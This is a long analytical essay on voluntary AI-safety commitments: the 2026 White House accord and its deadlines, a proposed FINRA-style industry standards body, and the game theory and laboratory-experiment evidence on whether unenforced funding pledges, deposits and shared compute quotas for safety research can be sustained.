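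The commitments also depended on who was in the White House. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep the promises they had made to the Biden administration. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, but the White House had only ever been able to enforce them by putting pressure on the companies, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected federal pressure to ease.

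### The accord of 2026 and its deadlines

Trump obtained his own promises on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems. It also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement. The Western Journal, a partisan conservative outlet, quotes much of the text in *White House Releases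 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, including an acknowledgment that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord is more specific about who should check a company's work than the 2023 commitments were. But it doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

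On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met with the companies and set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. The table is based on a Reuters report, carried by CNA, that quotes the White House statement.

| What the companies are to do | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" (Reuters' paraphrase) |
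| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" (Reuters' paraphrase) |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" (White House) |
| Have the independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" (White House) |

Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes these dates as "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites Semafor but calls the dates binding. The White House statement, as Reuters reports it, mentions no penalty for missing a date, and LaCasse writes that any repercussions are unknown.

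The deadlines are non-binding public targets in a voluntary agreement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), which is about right. A company that misses a date risks embarrassment and a worse relationship with the administration.

The accord's weakest wording applies to the most important step for monitoring, the meeting of each company's board committee, which is supposed to review whether the company has complied. The companies will only "aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee first met in April could say that it had aimed for January and been delayed.

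Even so, the accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. After 31 December, a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and which one, and a refusal to answer would be informative. A funding commitment could work the same way, with the recipient confirming on a fixed day that the money has arrived.

The task force could ask these questions itself. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work. That window ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its subjects. Either group could publish a list of which companies met which dates at almost no cost, but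 the White House hasn't said that anyone will.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could set common rules for the auditors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the work on 15 September. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

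The authority would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents and support outside groups that test models before release. It would also define how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This last task could affect funding, because a developer would find it harder to fulfil a pledge by relabelling ordinary product work if an outside body decided what counts as safety research.

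The companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, but the authority may not exist by then, so the companies could choose their auditors first and help write the qualifications afterwards. The planners disagree about whether the authority should test models itself. Some think the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has too few resources to test models thoroughly.

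The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Members' fees fund much of its work, and some of those fees are based on a firm's revenue. FINRA can collect them because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to be members, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

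The AI companies can copy FINRA's rulebook and committees themselves, but not the law that makes FINRA membership compulsory. They originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The proposed authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified, and the companies have announced no budget or fee formula. As things stand, a developer that refused to pay its fees or was expelled could keep selling its models.

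The authority would then depend on voluntary payments from the companies it was supposed to judge. FINRA's members also pay for their own regulator, but a broker who dislikes a ruling can't stop paying and stay in business. With only three founders, the authority could lose much of its budget if one withdrew, and its staff would know that when they wrote a critical report.

Customers could apply some of the missing pressure. If large buyers, insurers or government departments insisted on models from members in good standing, an expelled developer would lose sales. Some of the companies' representatives also still hope for a formal link with the government. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that early design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator for AI was viable and effective. Those choices surely include how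 members pay. A fee set as a share of revenue and paid several years ahead would protect the authority better than an annual gift.

### Whether any agreement requires funding

None of these accords obliges anyone to fund safety research. The 2026 White House accord comes closest, because companies must pay for auditors and internal teams to comply with it. But each company decides how much to spend, and the money goes toward checking its own models. The accord therefore doesn't reduce the free-riding problem, since the research most likely to be underfunded is the kind that every developer can use.

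The most recent agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, came out on 4 December 2026. The principles began at a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, ran the confidential discussions that followed. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. The Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that they also mention "potential existential risks".

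The principles call for the benefits and burdens of AI to be shared fairly, but they don't specify who would pay or how much. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They may influence what people expect of the companies, but nobody could use them to establish that a developer owed any money.

Agreements between governments don't appear to fill the funding gap. In February 2026 the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and others signed the New Delhi Declaration, which MeriTalk describes as non-binding. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven themes, but the declaration sets no contributions for safety research. The *Pax Silica Declaration* mainly concerns securing AI supply chains, such as energy and critical minerals. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international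 oversight of frontier AI, but the call itself provides no money for it. None of these agreements creates a liability pool for AI accidents, though proposals for one exist.

The United Kingdom will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI. According to the Associated Press, he told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of the technology. A serious agreement would probably need inspectors, researchers and a secretariat, so negotiators will have to decide whether each country pays an assessed contribution or chooses how much to give.

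## What game theory says about promises without an enforcer

None of these pledges and accords lets anyone collect money from a developer that stops paying. Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing if every party prefers to keep it even though no outside authority can compel them to. A funding commitment can be self-enforcing, but much depends on how soon the other payers would notice a missed payment and whether they would respond.

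### A fund with five payers

Suppose five developers set up a fund for safety research. Every year, each developer pays either $100 million or nothing. Every dollar in the fund is worth 40 cents to each of the five, including those that didn't pay, because all of them can use the research. The table shows how each developer fares in one year, in millions of dollars.

| Developers that pay | Result for each payer | Result for each non-payer |
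|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | – |
| 4 | 60 | 160 |
| 3 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | −20 | 80 |
| 1 | −60 | 40 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five pay, each developer gets $200 million of benefit from the fund's $500 million, or $100 million after subtracting its own payment. A developer that defaults alone gets $160 million, because it still benefits from the other four payments. Whatever the others do, a developer's own $100 million brings it only $40 million of benefit, so it is $60 million better off defaulting. If the game lasted a single year, all five would default and get nothing.

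When the game repeats every year, the others can respond to a default. Suppose the developers agree that if anyone defaults, everybody stops paying forever, a threat known as a grim trigger. Its force depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit received next year and lies between 0 and 1. A developer that always pays gets 100 every year, which is worth 100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100/(1 − δ) today. If the others notice a default within the year, the defaulter gets 160 once and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good as defaulting when

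100/(1 − δ) ≥ 160, which means δ ≥ 0.375.

If the others take three years to notice, the defaulter gets 160 in each of those years, which is worth 160(1 + δ + δ²) today. The condition then becomes δ³ ≥ 0.375, so δ must be at least about 0.72.

A company that can earn about 5% a year elsewhere has a δ of about 0.95, which passes both tests easily. But it may leave the game by next year because it goes bankrupt, is sold, or gets a chief executive who doesn't care about the fund. If the chance of leaving is 30% a year, next year's benefit arrives only 70% of the time, and the effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. That is enough if the others notice a default within one year, but not if they take three. The threat stops working once the yearly chance of leaving exceeds about 24% with the three-year delay, or about 60% with the one-year delay.

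In an industry this unstable, a fund's survival can therefore depend on prompt audits. A vague schedule does the same damage as a slow audit. A four-year delay, like the one built into OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge, raises the threshold in this game to about 0.78.

The threat also works only if the fund has no known end date. In the last year of a ten-year fund, developers have no later payments to lose, so they all default. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat fails in year nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Even in an open-ended fund with patient developers, the threat makes payment possible but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the others to default from the start, its best choice is to default too.

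### When punishers would rather forgive

The grim trigger has a more serious weakness, which economists call the renegotiation objection. After a default, all five developers are supposed to get nothing forever, but each could get $100 million a year if they forgave the defaulter and restarted the fund. They would probably talk it over and do that, and a developer that expects to be forgiven has little reason to pay.

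Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, looked for a punishment that treaty members would want to carry out. In the version he studied, the defaulter makes amends by paying while the others withhold their payments, and then everyone resumes paying. In the five-developer fund, the defaulter would lose $60 million in that year and the other four would get $40 million each. If they let it off instead, all five would pay and each would get $100 million. The threat still isn't credible, because punishing the defaulter would leave each of the other four $60 million worse off than letting it off.

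With only three developers, the threat is credible. Each developer gets $20 million when all three pay, but the two punishers get $40 million each in a year when the defaulter pays alone, so they prefer to punish. Barrett's general condition is that the number of members can't exceed (b + c)/d, where c is the cost of a payment, b is its value to a member that isn't paying, and d is its value to a member that is. For this fund, the limit is (40 + 100)/40 = 3.5, so at most three developers can sustain it, however patient they are.

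Barrett's second model assumes that countries always do what they have signed but are free not to sign. Under the same assumptions, three developers in the five-developer game would sign. If one of the three withdrew, the other two would lose $20 million each by continuing, so they would stop and the one that left would get nothing. A fourth developer has no reason to join, because it gets $120 million by staying out and would get $60 million by joining. Three developers therefore pay and two free-ride, for a combined gain of $300 million instead of the $500 million they would get if all five paid. A reputation for honesty gives the other two no reason to sign, because declining to sign doesn't break a promise.

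A larger group can sustain the fund only if there is less to gain from it. If each dollar were worth 25 cents to every developer, instead of 40, all five could keep contributing, but each would gain only $25 million a year. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gives up 149 to receive 150. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had already used two other models to reach a similar conclusion, that treaties without an enforcer achieve little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up his prediction as a choice between broad but shallow agreements and deep but narrow ones.

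Developers are companies, and Barrett warns that companies, unlike countries, can often write a contract and enforce it in court, so their agreement doesn't have to be self-enforcing. Where the law forbids companies to cooperate, they may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes collective forgiveness less likely. Competition law could therefore make a threat to stop paying more believable, though it could also make the fund harder to set up.

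### Holding a larger group together

Barrett's limit depends partly on the assumption that every other member punishes a defector. In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, Asheim and Holtsmark (2009) report that broad climate agreements can survive the renegotiation objection, and show that even a fully efficient one can if the discount factor is high enough.

This can work in the five-developer fund. Suppose that in the year after a default only two developers withhold payment, while the defaulter and the other two pay. The two that withhold get $120 million each, which is more than the $100 million they would get by forgiving, so they won't agree to forgive. The defaulter gets $20 million instead of $100 million. It gained $60 million by defaulting and loses $80 million a year later, so it prefers not to default if δ is at least 0.75. All five can then sustain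 the fund, but only if they are more patient than in the earlier example, where the effective δ was 0.665. The arrangement also requires two innocent developers to accept a bad year for the benefit of the two that withhold, which real companies might resent.

Another reply is to make the promises depend on each other. In *Price carbon — I will if you will*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argued that climate negotiators should seek a common commitment that each country accepts on condition that the others do. For the fund, each developer could name a payment, and all five would then pay the lowest amount named. A developer that lowered its figure by $1 million would save that million, but the fund would lose $5 million, which is worth $2 million to that developer. Each would therefore do best to name the full $100 million. If developers instead chose their own contributions, each would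 gain by promising less. The common rule removes that incentive, but it doesn't stop a developer from defaulting on the agreed payment.

A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only when enough parties have joined, also uses this condition. If nobody pays until all five have signed, a developer that stays out gets nothing, so it does better to sign. But if one refuses anyway, the other four can each gain $60 million a year by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the one that refused then gets $160 million. A developer that expects the others to do this will refuse to sign. A minimum of three is more credible, because two developers would lose money by going ahead alone. Most treaties end up with more members than the minimum, which Barrett takes to suggest that such clauses mainly help parties to coordinate.

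The members can also link payment to a benefit that outsiders can't get, such as access to government contracts or to shared information about attacks. In this game, a benefit worth more than $60 million a year to each member would make joining worthwhile whatever the others did. Barrett cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricts trade between members and non-members, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no mechanism to deter free-riding. Montreal's negotiators also had an easier task, because every industrial country stood to gain from a ban even if no other country adopted one.

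Threats to withhold linked benefits also have a credibility problem, because withholding them can hurt the members too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. For example, a government that promised to buy AI only from developers that pay into the fund might break that promise if a developer that didn't pay had the best model.

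A shallow agreement may also be better than it sounds. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models how membership changes over time when members cooperate only partly. In the model, broad, shallow, short-lived agreements produce better outcomes than narrow, deep, long-lived ones and leave nobody worse off. A series of modest, short agreements might therefore raise more in total than a ten-year promise. But the model is about a public good in general, so it doesn't account for the harm that uncertain funding does to a research group.

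### Deposits and other ways to bind oneself

All these devices rely on how other parties respond. Economists have also studied how a party can overcome time inconsistency by binding itself.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that picks the best policy afresh at each date can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses are built, they are worth protecting. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

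OpenAI kept the same kind of discretion when it reassessed the Superalignment team's compute every quarter. Each cut may have looked reasonable given what else the company could do with the chips. But researchers who expect cuts will avoid long projects or join another organisation, so the developer gets less from its promise even if it meant to keep that promise. A rule that sets the money aside before the yearly budget begins would help if managers can't easily repeal it.

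*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studies companies that support a deal by giving the other side a "hostage", something of value that they lose if they break the deal. A deposit is a simple hostage. Suppose each developer deposits D with a bank at the start of the year and loses it if it doesn't pay into the fund. A lone defaulter then gets $160 million − D instead of $160 million, while a developer that pays gets $100 million. Paying is better whenever D is more than $60 million.

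A developer saves $60 million by defaulting whatever the other four do, so the same figure applies in every case. Unlike the grim trigger, a deposit therefore works in a single year, in the last year of a fixed term, and for a developer that expects to leave the industry. In experiments that tested deposits with real money, people didn't always behave as the arithmetic predicts.

The deposit has to be larger if the defaulter gets some of its value back. If the bank passes a forfeited deposit to the safety fund, the defaulter still gets 40 cents of benefit from each dollar the fund spends on research, so it loses only 60% of the deposit. The deposit then has to exceed $100 million, the size of the payment itself. The deposit also has to be larger if defaults take time to detect. If a default goes unnoticed for three years, the developer saves $60 million each year, so a deposit that goes outside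 the fund would have to exceed $180 million, even ignoring interest.

By this measure Northlake's $10 million deposit is much too small, because 1% of its revenue could easily reach hundreds of millions. If Northlake cared only about money, it would forfeit the deposit and keep the rest of what it owed. The deposit secures at most the $10 million minimum, so it should grow with the payment it is meant to guarantee.

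Williamson also saw a risk that whoever holds the hostage may want to keep it. If safety researchers receive forfeited deposits, they have a reason to accuse a developer of defaulting. The best hostage is therefore worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. Sending forfeited deposits to a cause that benefits neither the developers nor the researchers would remove this incentive and bring the necessary deposit back down to $60 million.

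A deposit doesn't entirely remove the need for an enforcer, because a court may have to make the bank follow its instructions. But the court's job is much easier, because it has to decide only whether a payment arrived by a certain date, and the money is already outside the developer's control.

Deposits are good at keeping developers in a fund once they have joined, but getting them to make the deposits is harder. A developer that made one alone would be committed to paying $100 million for research worth $40 million to it. The bank could agree to return the deposits unless all five developers make one, but this is another minimum participation clause, and one developer would have the same temptation to hold out.

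### Safety promises in an AI race

In an AI race, keeping a safety promise slows a developer down and costs it money. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models these effects with two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions or skips them. Skipping them raises the chance of a disaster that destroys the developer's winnings.

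Before the race, the two developers can agree to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and if one breaks it, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment. A developer can also refuse to sign and take risks without penalty, but it gains less from refusing because most rivals that were willing to sign will then take risks too. Han and colleagues computed which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that copy whoever is doing well.

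The results depend on the probability of disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the race falls into three zones:

- Below about 33%, taking risks is best for the developers both individually and together. Developers that openly refuse to sign become the most common.
- Between about 33% and 78%, both would be better off acting safely, but each is tempted to take risks. In the lower part of this range, the most successful developers sign, comply and punish violators.
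- Above about 78%, it is in each developer's own interest to act safely, so a promise adds little.

If all developers face punishment for taking risks, including those that never promised anything, this also discourages risk-taking in the lowest zone, where it benefits developers as a group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and see voluntary commitments as a way to avoid it. They argue persuasively that punishment should slow the punisher less than the violator, because when it slows both equally, some developers that sign and then cheat survive.

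The case against over-regulation is weaker, because in the model a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but does not harm the public. Risk-taking can therefore count as socially desirable in a race with a 30% chance of disaster. If the model included harm to outsiders, precautions would be worth taking at much lower probabilities of disaster, and some developers that refuse to sign would be doing serious damage.

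The main model also has only two developers. This is the easy case in Barrett's theory, because two parties can always sustain full cooperation by threatening punishments they would want to carry out. Han and colleagues say the race can be extended to larger groups with the same qualitative results, but they leave commitments among more than two developers to future work. They suggest that legal contracts could secure compliance, and contrast this with the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extreme AI profits that they say needs considerable legal infrastructure. A contract would make the promise easier to keep, but it would also depend on an enforcer.

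Punishment also requires rivals to see what a developer is doing. Gan's companion paper on competing developers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cites a study by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities. Similarly, a slower audit raises the discount factor that the funding game requires.

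Developers may still want to be bound. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, finds a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to be worse off, on average, if they succeed. Giving firms a way to commit themselves can improve welfare in some of the situations the paper covers, but not all.

### Fixing a share of compute in advance

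A developer or regulator could also set a minimum share of compute for safety and keep it in place for years. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Developers could meet the safety minimum partly by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

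To discourage companies from relabelling other work as safety research, the proposal would require developers to publish the code and results of everything done with the safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to decide in detail whether a project was really about safety. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise once the system seemed to be producing safety progress.

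Publication would also help a voluntary version of the promise, because rivals could quickly see whether a developer was keeping it. But it would make free-riding worse, a problem that a legal requirement on every developer would avoid. The AI Futures Project also thinks developers might keep their most valuable methods out of published experiments, making the research less relevant to the models that matter.

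Gan tests shares of this kind in a model with one regulated developer. The developer starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI over that period, using a figure from an example by the AI Futures Project.

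Suppose customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If customers give up all the extra compute, a constant safety share can rise to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers that chance to about 51% for the same loss of services.

The AI Futures Project's plan starts the safety share low and raises it later, which fits poorly with this result. It starts low to give auditors time to find out whether they can enforce the rule. But if Gan is right about timing, each month spent testing the system at 5% does harm, and it would be better to do the testing before the dangerous period begins.

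A minimum share of compute for safety also has to be taken from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services immediately, while taking it from capability research delays better models and gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers does less harm if most of the compute freed once the frontier is finished could be used to serve them. If capability research uses more than about 64% of the compute, it becomes the better source. Based on Anthropic's filings, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 appears to have gone to something other than paying customers. On those figures, Gan concludes that compute for extra safety work should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below the 64% threshold.

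To estimate what a regulator loses by fixing a share early, Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work, which differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether its lessons still apply to stronger models. The regulator has to choose one constant split of compute that is feasible in every version. Gan compares this split with the constant split the regulator would have chosen if it had known which version was true.

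In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the early choice raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points under the 11.5% limit on lost services. This is partly because, without that side effect, the developer's progress and the loss to customers depend only on how it divides the compute, so the regulator knows in advance which splits stay within the limit. The ranking of those splits also hardly changes.

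The loss is much larger when safety work also speeds up capability. This side effect reduces the services lost to safety research, so a regulator that knew about it could make room for much more research. A regulator that doesn't know can then lose up to 5.9 percentage points if customers can use all the compute that becomes free at the end. The commercial success of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that this exception is serious.

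The result also depends on several other assumptions. Gan compares constant shares only with other constant shares. When the technology is known, moving from a constant share to a front-loaded one cuts the chance of catastrophe by nearly seven percentage points, far more than the regulator loses by not knowing the technology. The result is therefore a reason to commit early, but not to commit to a flat percentage. All 13 versions also make the same assumptions about when the danger arises, how customers value services and how quickly the returns to extra safety compute diminish. Even a share close to the best available can leave a 99% chance of catastrophe, as the chosen share does in the version where danger continues after the 18 months.

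For unenforced promises, the most important assumption in Gan's model is that a regulator exists. The regulator can see and enforce how the developer uses its compute, and the developer has no aims of its own. The model can therefore show what share of compute would be worth promising, but not whether a developer would keep the promise.

Real developers would also need better records before anyone could check whether they kept their promises. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but that estimate covers one week in 2026 and relies on best-effort labels. According to its prospectus, as Gan quotes it, the company plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

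## What laboratory experiments show about pledges, deposits and penalties

Economists can test these predictions by having people play similar games for real money. Most of the players are students at linked computers who don't know who else is in their group. Contrary to the theory, they pay more than selfish players would when payment is voluntary, and they often turn down agreements that would leave them better off.

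### The public goods game

The basic game resembles the five-developer fund, but with much smaller sums. In one common version, each of four players gets 20 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pot, whether or not they contributed. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 points. A player who gives nothing while the others give everything ends with 44, and if nobody gives, they all stay at 20. The experimenters exchange the points for cash at the end.

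Selfish players would give nothing, but people who play such a game once typically give about half their money. Many are conditional cooperators, who give if they expect others to. A pledge that nobody can enforce might still influence them by changing what they expect others to do.

### What pledges change

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) asked groups to reach a fixed sum over several rounds of contributions. If a group fell short, its players had a 50% chance of losing all the money they had kept. In some groups, players could announce what they intended to give. These announcements made groups much more likely to reach the sum, and inequality between players made them less likely to.

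Pledges work better when there is a fixed target, because even a selfish player may gain by making the payment that reaches it. The players mainly need to agree on who pays what. Cooperation is harder when they don't know how much is enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 240 people played in groups of six, with $40 each and ten rounds of contributions. A group that missed its target lost 90% of its remaining money. All the groups exchanged non-binding pledges, but they cooperated less when the target was very uncertain. Nobody knows how much safety research is enough either, so AI developers can't count on a target to make them keep their pledges.

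In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied a game in which players always earned more by keeping their money. They divided 195 students into groups of five and gave each student five cheap chips, worth €0.10 each, and 15 expensive ones, worth €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, to zero at 100 chips.

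Every group set a target, then each player made a pledge and paid in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another, either before paying, between the two payments or afterwards. They used the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Because all the groups made pledges, the experiment shows what such a review adds to pledges, but not what pledges achieve by themselves.

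The reviews clearly raised promises. Without a review, players proposed an average target of about 79 chips. A review before or after the payments raised this by about 13, and pledges rose too. But payments didn't rise by a statistically significant amount in any version. The largest increase was 19%, when the review came at the end, and it cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. If reviews had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time.

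The experiment had only nine or ten groups in each version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and 19% more money would be useful to a research fund. It leaves open whether reviews raise payments, but gives little reason to rely on them. Other experimenters have found lasting gains from a different form of pledge and review, possibly because it let conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, test their partners without risk.

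Barrett and Dannenberg's results for individual players are more useful for judging a particular pledge. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little. If developers behave similarly, their refusal to pledge a substantial sum is better evidence of what they will pay than a generous pledge.

A few free riders could also spoil the outcome for a whole group. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 of the five players gave at most five of their 20 chips in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the 11 most successful groups. Conditional cooperators cut their second payments once they saw that others weren't paying. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players persist when their group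 was behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

### Groups that bind themselves

If pledges don't get free riders to contribute, a group could agree to punish them. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether people would set up such an arrangement when anyone could stay outside it and still benefit from the others' payments. Students in Amsterdam played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to be bound to contribute all 20 of their points. Those who were willing learned how many others had agreed, then voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous yes. If the plan went ahead, its members split a fee of two points and the computer took their full contributions, while everyone else could still give nothing.

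Kosfeld and colleagues ran one version in which each point in the pot gave every player 0.4 points and another in which it gave 0.65. The table shows how often the willing players went ahead.

| Players willing to bind themselves | Went ahead when a point paid 0.4 | Went ahead when a point paid 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

The third row is hard to explain if players care only about their own earnings. In the 0.4 version, three members who bind themselves get about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. Yet at least one of them usually voted no, probably because the fourth player, who gives nothing, would get 44. In the five-developer fund, theory predicts that three developers would pay and two would pay nothing. These results suggest that people often won't accept such an arrangement even when it would benefit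 them.

Their refusals were expensive, but they may also have encouraged others to join. Players in this experiment often called off the deal when someone didn't join, even though the threat to do so isn't credible in theory. A holdout therefore risked ending up with nothing. Most of the arrangements players set up included all four of them, and these became more common as the rounds went on. By the final rounds, between 70% and 100% of groups had an arrangement in place. On average, players contributed more than in comparison groups that couldn't bind themselves.

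Company directors might care less about fairness than students do and accept the small gain. But AI developers compete with one another, and a rival that receives the research without paying can spend the savings on overtaking those that paid. Directors could therefore reject a partial agreement for purely commercial reasons.

### Deposits

Members of the groups in Amsterdam couldn't default, because the computer took their points. In *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2009), Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed using refundable deposits to secure payment when nobody has the power to take it. The deposits are binding only if everyone pays one.

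Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits and varied how many players had to join for an agreement to take effect. Groups came close to the best possible result when everyone had to join, but deposits worked far less well, and were sometimes disruptive, when the agreement could go ahead with only some of the players. One possible reason is that members resented those who stayed out, as players in Amsterdam seem to have done.

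In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that even deposits too small to deter default helped groups provide more of the public good, although in theory they shouldn't have. The agreements remained effective when players were unsure how much they would benefit. They think the deposits helped players coordinate, perhaps because handing over money early reassures conditional cooperators more than a statement does. Northlake's $10 million deposit might do some good as a signal, although the company could still profit by forfeiting it.

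Enforcement can also cost so much that it defeats its purpose. McEvoy (2008) reports experiments in which members of an agreement could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Total contributions fell, partly because many members defaulted and partly because an agreement needed more members to be worth joining. Contributions rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join. An AI safety fund that pays for its own auditors would also bear enforcement costs, though these would be small beside payments of $100 million.

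The full-participation rule is harder to apply outside a laboratory, where the list of players isn't fixed. A new frontier developer could appear three years after five others had paid their deposits. If the agreement was suspended until the newcomer joined, the newcomer could hold up everyone's payments, but if it stayed in force, the members would be in the kind of partial agreement that worked badly in the experiments. The contract would have to cover this case in advance, perhaps by requiring all developers above a certain size to join within a year and letting members reduce their payments if one refused.

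### One commitment for everybody

Another way to reassure conditional cooperators is a common commitment, in which the lowest amount anyone names applies to everyone. MacKay, Cramton and colleagues proposed it for climate talks, and Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested it in the laboratory in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*. Ockenfels had helped write the proposal, but he and Schmidt registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

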